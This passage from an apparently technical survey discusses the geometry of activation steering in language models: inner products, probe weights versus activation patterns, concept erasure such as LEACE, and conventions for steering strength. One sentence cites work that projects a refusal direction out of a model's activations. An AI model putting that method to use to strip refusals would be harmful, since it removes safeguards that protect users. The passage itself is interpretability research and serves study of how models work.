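which is the rule for steering vectors. If M is instead the identity in every coordinate system, the conversion holds up only under rotations and reflections. Uniform rescaling preserves the direction but not the length. For this reason, Yao and colleagues consider adding probe weights to an activation a stronger assumption than comparing them with a steering vector by cosine similarity.

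### The shortest step that changes a score

One way to choose among the vectors that raise the score is to take the shortest. Suppose the score should rise by c, so w·v = c, and the length to minimize is the one defined by M. The dot product w·v equals the M-inner product of M^(-1)w and v, since (M^(-1)w)·(Mv) = w·v. For a vector of a given length, this inner product is largest when the vector is parallel to M^(-1)w. The shortest step is therefore

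v = c M^(-1)w / (w·(M^(-1)w)).

The denominator makes the score rise by exactly c. The table applies the formula to the example, with c = 1.

| Inner product | Shortest step | Euclidean length | Length in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, M = I | (0.0099, 0.099) | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Covariance-based, M = Σ^(-1) | (0.5, 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The Euclidean step is one-fifth as long as the covariance-based step in Euclidean length, but 1.4 times as long in standard deviations. It moves almost entirely along the second coordinate, where each unit raises the score ten times as much as in the first, and shifts that coordinate by one standard deviation. The covariance-based step moves both coordinates by half a standard deviation. A researcher who used ordinary length in the rescaled coordinates would get (0.5, 0.5), which is the covariance-based step.

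RAPTOR's steering rule, which Gao and colleagues took from an earlier method called GCAV, is this formula with M = I. The researcher picks a target probability, such as 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.2. If an activation already meets the target, the rule leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it adds the unit vector w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, multiplied by (target score − current score)/‖w‖. Gao and colleagues describe this strength as minimal. It is the smallest strength that reaches the target along w, and no edit in another direction reaches the target with a smaller Euclidean length.

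If an activation in the example has a score of 0, the rule adds (0.022, 0.22), which shifts the second coordinate by 2.2 standard deviations. The covariance-based step to the same target adds (1.1, 0.11), which shifts each coordinate by 1.1 standard deviations.

RAPTOR also switches inner products, applying the L2 penalty in standardized coordinates but choosing the shortest steering step in raw ones. If Gao and colleagues had computed the step in standardized coordinates and then converted it to raw ones, they would have multiplied each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation rather than divided by it. In the example, dividing gives the direction (1, 10) and multiplying gives (1, 0.1).

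The length of a step can also be measured by how much it changes the model's output. Park and colleagues used the KL divergence a step causes, for activations that directly determine a probability distribution, as final-layer activations do for the next token. The best step then adds a multiple of w to the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, rather than to the activation. A small step v changes this average by Hv, where H is the covariance of the output vectors under the same probabilities. Setting Hv = tw for a small number t gives v = tH^(-1)w, which is the shortest-step direction with M = H. H depends on the model's prediction, so the best step for the same probe varies with the text.

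### Weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists had already met this problem in classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a large weight on an electrode doesn't mean the electrode picks up the brain process of interest. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

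In their simplest example, one electrode records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), and the second electrode's weight is as large as the first's even though it carries no signal. In another example, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each class the electrodes have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second electrode gets the larger weight, although its average is the same in both classes, because it helps cancel noise in the first.

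Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and distinguish it from an activation pattern, which records how strongly each channel expresses the score. They model the data as the score times a pattern, plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score, and prove that only one pattern fits this description. For a single probe it is

Σ_tot w / (w·(Σ_tot w)),

where Σ_tot is the covariance over all the data. In the second example, multiplying the covariance by (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0), so the pattern correctly shows nothing at the second electrode.

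The pattern is also the shortest step that raises the score by 1 if length is measured with M = Σ_tot^(-1). Each entry is the slope from a regression of the corresponding coordinate on the score, so adding the pattern to an activation changes each coordinate by the amount that usually accompanies a one-point rise in the score.

Multiplying Fisher's weights by either the within-class covariance or Σ_tot gives a multiple of the difference in means, δ, so both covariances give the same step. Haufe and colleagues note that filters and patterns can be proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated, but the channels must also have equal variances. In the two-number example, the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class but have different variances, so the weights (1, 10) and the pattern (0.5, 0.05) point in very different directions.

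Language models show a similar gap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares weights and patterns for 150 probes covering 25 tasks at three layers of two models. The probes separate what the paper calls recovering states from failed ones. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Between the pattern and δ, the median was 0.99 in both models.

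The paper also trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

The pattern closely matches δ partly by construction. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a least-squares probe's pattern is exactly the covariance between the activations and the labels, which for two classes is a multiple of δ. Converting a probe with the covariance of its own training data therefore mostly returns a vector the researcher could have found by subtracting the two class means. The conversion is more useful to someone who has a probe but not its training examples and can estimate a covariance from unlabeled text.

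The pattern has a drawback as a steering vector because it includes everything that tends to change with the score. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, adding the pattern also makes activations look like those of longer statements.

A researcher who wants to keep some other property fixed can require that a second probe's score stay the same. In the two-number example this settles the step completely:

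- Keeping the second coordinate fixed gives (1, 0).
- Keeping the first coordinate fixed gives (0, 0.1).
- Keeping the score of the probe (1, −10) fixed gives (0.5, 0.05), because that probe's scores are uncorrelated with the original probe's within each class.

All three steps raise the original score by 1. If there are as many independent probes as coordinates, no inner product is needed. Haufe and colleagues show that the patterns are then the columns of the inverse transpose of the matrix whose columns are the filters. Language models have thousands of coordinates, and researchers rarely have that many meaningful probes, so they need an inner product to determine how an edit changes the parts of the activation that the probes don't measure.

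### Do raw probe weights steer worse?

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested probes and the difference in means on the same concepts. They used two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept, such as "terms related to programming errors", had 144 training examples, half expressing the concept.

For detection, they measured AUROC on separate examples, including hard negatives that use a related word in another sense. For steering, they added each method's vector while the model answered general instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

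| Model and layer | Detection: probe | Detection: difference in means | Steering: probe | Steering: difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.095 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.091 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.108 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.099 | 0.158 |
| Average | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.098 | 0.239 |

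The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well on average. Both steered poorly compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

We would expect this gap if covariance were a better guide than Euclidean length to how activations should move. But the benchmark doesn't test this directly, which would require steering with Σ_tot w for the same probes, and its design allows at least three other explanations.

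Wu and colleagues tuned the probe's learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of training passes for how well it detected ten concepts, while the difference in means has nothing to tune. Tiwari and colleagues found that settings that barely change their truth probes' accuracy can change the direction substantially, so tuning for detection gives little control over steering.

The form of the probe may also matter. Wu and colleagues kept the probe's weights at unit length during training and gave it no bias term. With its weights fixed at unit length, the probe can't rescale its scores to fit the data, and without a bias term, its direction depends on where the origin of the activations lies.

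The last concerns steering strength. Wu and colleagues set the coefficient by multiplying the largest score the vector produced on the detection data by one of 14 factors, from 0.2 to 5. They picked the best factor for each concept on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. But a unit vector produces small scores if activations vary little along it, and probe weights tend to favor such directions. In the two-number example, the standard deviation of the activations is 0.17 along the weights and 1.11 along δ, so the same factor would give the probe a step about 6.5 times shorter than a step along δ. If the best strength for some probes lay above the tested range, their steering scores are too low.

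Sadeghi and Becker avoided these problems. They computed directions with the formula (Σ + λI)^(-1)δ, which needs no training, and compared them at steering strengths that had the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing.

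Their family of directions can also be read as a family of inner products. If f is Fisher's probe, then δ = Σf, so

(Σ + λI)^(-1)δ = (Σ + λI)^(-1)Σf = M^(-1)f, with M = I + λΣ^(-1).

Increasing λ therefore changes the direction in the same way as keeping Fisher's probe fixed and moving from the Euclidean inner product toward Σ^(-1). This assumes that Σ is invertible, which their estimated covariance was not. On this reading, a strong L2 penalty partly converts the weights into a steering vector, which may be why some heavily penalized probes steer well.

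However, the results don't single out Σ^(-1). For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than δ. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for fitting matched those used for steering, and it varied with the layer and how the researchers applied the vector.

### Steering vectors optimized at a fixed length

A researcher can search for the vector with the largest effect instead of starting from a probe. Longer vectors usually have larger effects, so the search needs a limit on length, and the choice of length helps determine the direction.

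*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives an example with an exact solution. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many learned directions, called features. The method selects some features and looks for the combination of them, v, that maximizes u·v and has Euclidean length 1, where u is a vector that measures the gain from steering.

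If v can be any vector of length 1, the choice that maximizes the gain u·v is u divided by its length. But u maps a steering vector to a number, as a probe's weights map an activation to a number, so using u as the edit is the same step as adding probe weights to activations. The result depends on the inner product used to measure length. If the squared length of v is v·(Mv), the best vector of length 1 is M^(-1)u / √(u·(M^(-1)u)). Minimizing the length at a fixed gain gives the same direction as maximizing the gain at a fixed length.

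Restricting v to the selected features reduces its dependence on the inner product. With one feature, only the sign is left to choose, but with several, the solution is the perpendicular projection of u onto their span, apart from a small term for numerical stability, and which projection is perpendicular still depends on M.

The same reasoning applies when the effect is a complicated function of v, such as the probability of a desired answer. Suppose v is the best vector with v·(Mv) = r², where r is the permitted length, and let g be the gradient of the effect at v. A small change to v that keeps its length fixed can't increase the effect, so g must be a multiple of Mv, and v must be parallel to M^(-1)g. The gradient therefore takes the place of the probe weights. It generally changes with v, so the best direction can depend on r as well as on M. The inner product stops mattering only if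 the best vector of any length is shorter than r.

Searching for several vectors at once adds another Euclidean condition. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers several generations of text apart from one another. Its vectors lie on a Stiefel manifold, which requires them to be perpendicular to one another and equal in length. In the two-number example, (1, 0.1) and (0.1, −1) meet both requirements in the original coordinates. After the rescaling they become (1, 1) and (0.1, −10), with lengths of 1.4 and 10 and a cosine of −0.70, so the method would exclude them.

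A fixed length can also make a good steering vector harder to find. *AxBench* included a "supervised steering vector", trained to raise the probability of answers that contain the concept. Wu and colleagues did not hold this vector to unit length because they found it hard to steer with under that constraint. It still had the lowest steering score of any method, 0.026.

Unit length alone doesn't explain that failure, because Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also uses a unit vector and scored 0.543, the best result among the methods that add a vector. ReFT-r1 multiplies its vector by a coefficient that depends on how strongly the text expresses the concept. But it is also trained for detection and steering together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficient.

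### Removing a direction

Some edits remove a property instead of adding it, usually by orthogonal projection. For a unit vector v, this replaces an activation h with h − (v·h)v, the part of h perpendicular to v. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and others, who estimated a single difference-in-means vector for refusing requests, added it to activations at its full length, and in a separate experiment projected it out. The projection doesn't depend on the vector's length, but it does depend on the inner product that defines which vectors are perpendicular.

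A more general edit separates the two roles that v plays:

h − (u·h)v, with u·v = 1.

Here v is the direction to remove. The vector u is applied to each activation h like a probe's weights, and u·h determines how much of v to subtract, so activations with u·h = 0 don't change. The researcher therefore has to choose which activations to leave unchanged as well as which direction to remove. Orthogonal projection sets u = v/(v·v), which leaves activations orthogonal to v unchanged.

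Projecting out a probe's weights can leave much of the class information in the activations. In the two-number example, it sets every score of the original probe to zero, but the difference between the class averages is still (0.98, −0.098), and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 before. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by repeatedly training a new probe and projecting out its weights.

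*LEACE* (2023) shows that this can remove far more dimensions than necessary, using an experiment on parts of speech in BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common label. The paper's own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), erased all the linear information by removing 17 dimensions.

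The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. With two classes, the edit must therefore remove δ, so v = δ. LEACE picks the u that changes the activations least on average, and the paper proves that this edit is the smallest under every inner product.

For two classes a short calculation confirms the theorem. Assume the activations have mean zero. The edit moves h by −(u·h)δ, and the average squared length of this move under M is

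(u·(Σ_tot u)) × (δ·(Mδ)).

The inner product appears only in the second factor, which doesn't involve u. The best u therefore minimizes u·(Σ_tot u) subject to u·δ = 1, whatever M is. By the same reasoning as for the shortest step, this u is a multiple of Σ_tot^(-1)δ, which points along Fisher's probe. An edit could also move activations in other directions, but with this u such movement is uncorrelated with u·h, so it can only add to the average squared length.

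LEACE thus measures activations with Fisher's probe and moves them along the difference in means. In the two-number example, u is (0.5, 5), and the average squared change is 39 percent smaller than when δ is removed by orthogonal projection. This percentage is the same whichever inner product is used to measure the change, because both edits move activations along the same line.

The theorem doesn't remove the need for an inner product in steering. Many directions raise one probe's score, whereas an edit that defeats every linear probe must move activations along δ. The theorem also concerns the average over a dataset and covers only affine edits, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector. The dataset's covariance acts much like a metric. In the example, LEACE takes the shortest step under M = Σ^(-1) that brings each activation's score to zero.

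Edits that remove the same linear information can affect a model very differently, depending on what else they change. The LEACE paper removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, using both LEACE and SAL, which removes the same linear information but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL also lacks a constant term, which may account for some of the difference. Someone who used only SAL would conclude that the model depends much more on part-of-speech information than someone who used LEACE would.

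The smallest edit isn't always the most useful, because the property being removed may be correlated with one worth keeping. When the LEACE paper removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses an alternative called SPLINCE, which also defeats every linear probe for the unwanted property but preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label. If c is the vector of those covariances, an edit of the form h − (u·h)δ preserves them only if u·c = 0. If only the first coordinate in the two-number example is correlated with the task label, then u must be (0, 10) and, under every inner product, the average squared change is two-thirds larger than with LEACE.

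## What does a fixed steering strength hold fixed?

Papers on steering usually report the coefficient α as the strength of an intervention. But the edit is αv, so α means little unless the reader also knows how the researcher set the length of v. Conventions for this differ, so two papers that both report α = 2 may describe edits of very different sizes.

### The conventions

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which subtracts a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting one, such as "Hate" from "Love". It then adds c times this raw difference to the activations for a new text, with c typically below 15 in magnitude. Under a change of coordinates, the difference changes in the same way as a steering vector, so the same c gives the same edit in every coordinate system, and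 no inner product is involved. However, at the same c, a pair of prompts whose activations are twice as far apart gives an edit twice as long.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaces the single pair with a whole dataset of contrasting pairs. As Yao and colleagues point out, the method then equalizes the lengths of the vectors across behaviors but not across layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives a formula for this. If m is the average length of all the behaviors' vectors at a layer, the edit is

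α(m/‖v‖)v,

so at that layer α = 1 adds the same length for sycophancy as for refusal. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) instead rescales an averaged vector to the average length of the vectors that went into it. This lengthens the vector unless they all point the same way.

Raj notes that α still isn't comparable across layers or models, because their activations differ in length. He therefore also reports η = |α|m/r, the length of the edit divided by the average length r of an unsteered activation at the layer.

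Other methods set the steering strength relative to activation length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales a unit vector by the length of each activation it steers. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) uses the median length at the layer, measured once on a reference passage. In the second paper, a dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30 percent as long as the median activation. If that vector is perpendicular to an activation of median length, the result is only about 4 percent longer than the original activation.

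*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads by ασ along a unit vector, where α is the steering strength and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that vector. Yao and colleagues show that this shift transforms correctly when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, because σ scales by the same factor as the activations.

A researcher can also scale a steering vector to the length of another vector. Wollschläger and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, scaled an optimized refusal vector to the length of the difference in means. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses a length-matched vector to insert an activation into a language model that describes it in words. Increasing the strength beyond the original formula's value helped only slightly overall, but it raised performance on hallucinations from 79 to 85 percent.

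A rotation turns the activation toward the steering vector without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this within a plane that contains the steering direction. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) states that the usual formula for Angular Steering changes the activation's length, but the formula it prints only replaces the activation's component in the plane with another of equal length, so the activation's length stays the same.

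In the table, a hat marks a vector scaled to length one, and "similarities" are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

| Convention | Edit | What a fixed coefficient holds fixed | Changes of coordinates that preserve it | The same coefficient at another layer or in another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | c(h₊ − h₋) | multiple of a measured difference | any invertible matrix, with or without a shift | same multiple of a different vector, of any length |
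| Fixed length | αv̂ | Euclidean length of the edit | rotations, reflections, shifts | larger or smaller share of the activation |
| Equal length across behaviors | α(m/‖v‖)v | multiple of the layer's average vector length | similarities, shifts | m changes, and so does its ratio to activation length |
| Share of activation length | α‖h‖v̂ | length of the edit relative to the activation | similarities | same share |
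| Standard deviations | ασv̂ | step relative to the spread along v̂ | similarities, shifts | same number of standard deviations |
| Matched length | α(‖u‖/‖v‖)v | length relative to a reference vector u | similarities, and shifts if u is a difference | depends on u there |
| Rotation | turn h toward v̂ | length of the activation, and the angle if chosen | similarities | same angle |

Two of these conventions depend on the origin, because adding a constant vector to every activation changes activation lengths and the angles between activations and v. It does not change differences or standard deviations.

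Under every convention that normalizes a vector, rescaling the coordinates unequally can change the effect of a fixed steering strength. In the two-number example, the probe has weights (1, 10), the difference in means is δ = (1, 0.1), the activation is h = (0.8, 0.02), and every coefficient is 1. The table gives the rise in the probe's score under each convention, applied in the original coordinates and after multiplying the second coordinate by 10.

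| Convention | Original coordinates | Second coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw δ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Length 1 along δ | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| δ scaled to the average length of itself and a second behavior's vector, (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Length of h, along δ | 1.59 | 1.17 |
| One standard deviation along δ | 2.22 | 1.73 |
| Second coordinate only, matched to the length of δ | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| Rotation of h all the way onto δ | 0.59 | 0.17 |

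The standard-deviation rule is similar to a fully invariant rule, but it depends on the coordinate system because it computes σ after scaling v to unit Euclidean length. The invariant rule instead divides δ by √(δ·(Σ_tot^(-1)δ)), where Σ_tot is the covariance over both classes. This gives 0.87δ and a rise of 1.73 in either coordinate system. It requires an invertible covariance, and therefore more activations than coordinates.

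### How much activation lengths vary

If every activation at a layer had the same length, a fixed-length edit would be the same as an edit whose length is proportional to the activation's. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much activation lengths vary three-quarters of the way through seven models, on ten kinds of text from news to computer code. The table gives the coefficient of variation of the lengths (standard deviation divided by mean), averaged over the ten kinds of text.

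| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

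At the last prompt token, lengths cluster tightly in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma, where the figure also depends heavily on the text, at 17 percent for biomedical questions and 88 percent for scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is because Gemma applies normalization after a layer's components as well as before them.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients of variation between 2.5 and 7.3 percent at the last token for four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper uses this to justify treating activations as points on a sphere. That is a reasonable approximation for the Llama and Qwen models in the table, but a poor one for Gemma-2-9B.

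The more activation lengths vary, the more the relative size of a fixed-length edit varies. In Gemma, a last-token activation one standard deviation shorter than average is about half the average length, so the same αv̂ is about twice as large relative to that activation as to an average one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding difference is 9 percent.

The figures for all prompt tokens are much larger because they mix positions whose activations have very different lengths. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can be far longer than the rest. If a researcher steers every position and scales each edit by the current activation's length, the edit at the first token can therefore be very large. The median rule in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* avoids this by excluding the first token from the measurement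 and using one length at every position.

*Angular Steering* notes that activation lengths also tend to grow from layer to layer, which makes additive coefficients sensitive to the layer. Aparin and Gaintseva saw the same growth. A step of fixed length is thus a smaller relative change in later layers.

Differences between models can be far larger. Sadeghi and Becker's variances imply that a typical coordinate varies at least 600 times as much in Gemma-3-12B-it as in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a step that severely disrupts LLaMA could have almost no effect on Gemma.

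### Angle and length

An additive edit changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separate the two effects by writing

h = r(cs + √(1 − c²) p),

where r is the length of h, s is the unit steering vector, c is the cosine similarity between h and s, and p is a unit vector perpendicular to s. Adding αs leaves the perpendicular part of h untouched. A rotation that brings the cosine to a new value γ gives

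r(γs + √(1 − γ²) p),

which keeps the length but shrinks the perpendicular part. Addition can reach the same cosine with

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c),

and the activation then has length r√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²).

If an activation starts perpendicular to s, adding enough of s to bring their cosine to 0.3 makes the activation 5 percent longer, and adding enough to bring it to 0.7 makes the activation 40 percent longer. Rotating the activation to a cosine of 0.7 keeps its length the same but shrinks the part perpendicular to s, which holds everything else the activation encodes, to 71 percent of its original length.

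They also tested whether concepts depend on activation length at all. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on raw activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the length alone. The first two kinds were about equally accurate, and the third was close to chance. This is weak evidence in Llama and Qwen, where lengths are nearly constant, so dividing by them can hardly matter. The result was the same in Gemma, where it is more informative because lengths vary so much.

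They then steered each model by addition, with a different α for each token, and by rotation, so that both methods gave every token the same cosine γ. At high γ, rotation damaged general abilities more. It increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than addition did, and it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

In a further test, each activation was rotated and then multiplied by β. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measures of the steered concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The largest β tested, 1.2, was the best in every run at that angle, so the optimum may be higher. For an activation that starts perpendicular to s, β = 1.4 at this angle gives the additive edit.

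These results complicate the argument for rotation in *Angular Steering*. Many current models apply RMSNorm before each component, which divides the activation by the root of its mean squared entry and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The next component therefore receives the same input whether or not an earlier edit changed the activation's length. But the residual stream keeps the extra length, so each later layer's output changes its direction less. Aparin and Gaintseva propose instead that a longer activation has more room for other information, and their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

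Length matters in only some comparisons. With one α for all tokens, rescaling each steered activation to its original length made almost no difference. Turning every activation by the same angle also preserves length, but it raised perplexity much more at high strengths. It is not clear why length has a large effect when each token reaches the same cosine and almost none when every token gets the same vector. All the tests used a single layer per model.

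Describing an edit by angle and length is clearer than reporting α alone, but angle and length still depend on the Euclidean inner product. In the two-number example, the angle between the activation (0.8, 0.02) and δ is 4 degrees in the original coordinates and 31 degrees after the rescaling.

### Averaging before or after normalizing

A researcher who averages many difference vectors must also decide whether to scale each one to length one first. Scaling them can change the direction of the average as well as its length.

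Suppose nine difference vectors are (1, 0) and the tenth is (0, 10). Their raw average is (0.9, 1), which points 48 degrees from the first axis because the tenth vector is so much longer than the others. The average of the unit vectors is (0.9, 0.1), which points 6 degrees from that axis.

Neither average is always better. The raw average is equivariant under any invertible linear change of coordinates, but the unit-length average depends on the units. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 before normalizing, the unit vectors stay the same, and converting their average back to the original units gives (0.9, 0.01) instead of (0.9, 0.1).

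In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared averaging raw difference vectors with averaging them after scaling each to unit length. They tested 20 concepts, each with 500 difference vectors per layer from 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions. They searched for the best layer and coefficient for each averaged vector and scored the results from 0 to 100 for expressing the concept coherently. In Gemma 3 27B, averaging unit vectors improved the score on 12 of the 20 concepts and never lowered it by more than a point. The largest gain was 6.54 points, for a concept that made the model keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A few of that concept's difference vectors were roughly ten times longer than the rest.

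The gain tended to be larger when the lengths of the difference vectors varied more (correlation 0.65). This pattern did not hold in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths varied less. Robertson and colleagues recommend unit-length averaging by default only for Gemma 3 27B.

The two averages can point in different directions only if the difference vectors do, and mainly when the long vectors point in different directions from the short ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found, across 36 behavior datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, that steering was more reliable when the difference vectors pointed in similar directions. The choice of averaging method is therefore likely to matter most for concepts that are already hard to steer.

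### What happens as the coefficient grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out the effect of α in a simplified model. Each context has its own activation h, a matrix W turns h into one score per possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly and that v is the raw difference between the mean activations of contexts that express a concept and contexts that don't.

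In such a model, a token's score equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. Adding αv therefore multiplies the probability of each token z by

e^(αM(z))

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the contexts with the concept minus its average in those without. This gives α a meaning that involves no lengths, because M(z) depends only on probabilities. With α = 1, each token's log-probability shifts by the full average difference between the two kinds of context, apart from the rescaling.

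A token gains probability as long as its M(z) is above the current average of M over the model's predictions. That average rises with α, so most tokens gain at first and then lose. The tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and those with the lowest keep losing. Take three tokens with M equal to 2, 1 and 0:

| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
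| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at a smaller α than tokens within it. The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as α grows. When α is small, the increase in prediction loss on the training data is proportional to α², so halving α removes about three-quarters of the increase. The constant of proportionality is half the variance of M over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss.

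Real transformers also normalize activations, which limits the effect of a very large coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the output approaches a fixed distribution that depends only on the direction of v and the sign of α, not on the prompt, and the prediction loss levels off. This happens only when the added vector is much longer than the activations, so the α required depends on the layer, the model and the length convention.

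They tested the predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters and on 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine. As α increased, most of the tokens they tracked became more probable and then less probable. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near α = 0 and flat for large α. The S-shaped curve for the concept was less regular, partly because the language model that judged the outputs counted loosely related words such as "cold" as signs of evil. Steering at early layers fit the theory less well.

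The plotted tokens were the most probable ones at α = 200 for raw difference vectors and at α = 2,000 for normalized ones. Both sets of plots had the predicted shape, despite the tenfold difference in the coefficient.

To choose α, they suggest first finding the largest value at which the output has not yet degenerated. A researcher can then search below that value for the α that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the rise in prediction loss within a set limit. Raj uses a similar rule, with limits of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy in three general benchmarks. Both rules base the strength on its effect on the model's outputs, so the length convention affects only which coefficients the researcher tries.

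## Can the choice of norm change which intervention looks stronger?

To claim that one steering vector works better than another, a researcher has to apply both in comparable amounts, which usually means giving them equal Euclidean length. For example, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering vector with five random vectors of the same length. Researchers can instead scale the vectors so that they disturb the model's predictions equally, which can reverse the ranking that equal length gives.

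### How much a small step changes the output

The KL divergence between a model's next-token predictions before and after steering is zero when the coefficient c is zero, and it is never negative. It therefore has a minimum at c = 0 and no term proportional to c. For a small step cv, the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½c² v·(Fv).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small changes in the activation along each direction. At the final layer, F is Park and colleagues' matrix H, the covariance of the tokens' output vectors. A small change v at an earlier layer becomes roughly Jv at the final layer, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one, so F at that earlier layer is JᵀHJ.

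In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret v·(Fv) at the final layer as the variance of the changes in token scores when v is added, weighting each token by its probability. Raising a single token's score by 1 gives a variance of 0.25 if the token has probability 0.5, but only about 0.001 if it has probability 0.001. Raising every score by the same amount gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

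Under a change of coordinates, J becomes JA^(-1), so F becomes A^(-T)FA^(-1) and v·(Fv) does not change. F therefore plays the same role as the matrix M in earlier sections, but it is determined by the model. F might not define an inner product, since some nonzero vectors may have no effect on the output and so have length zero.

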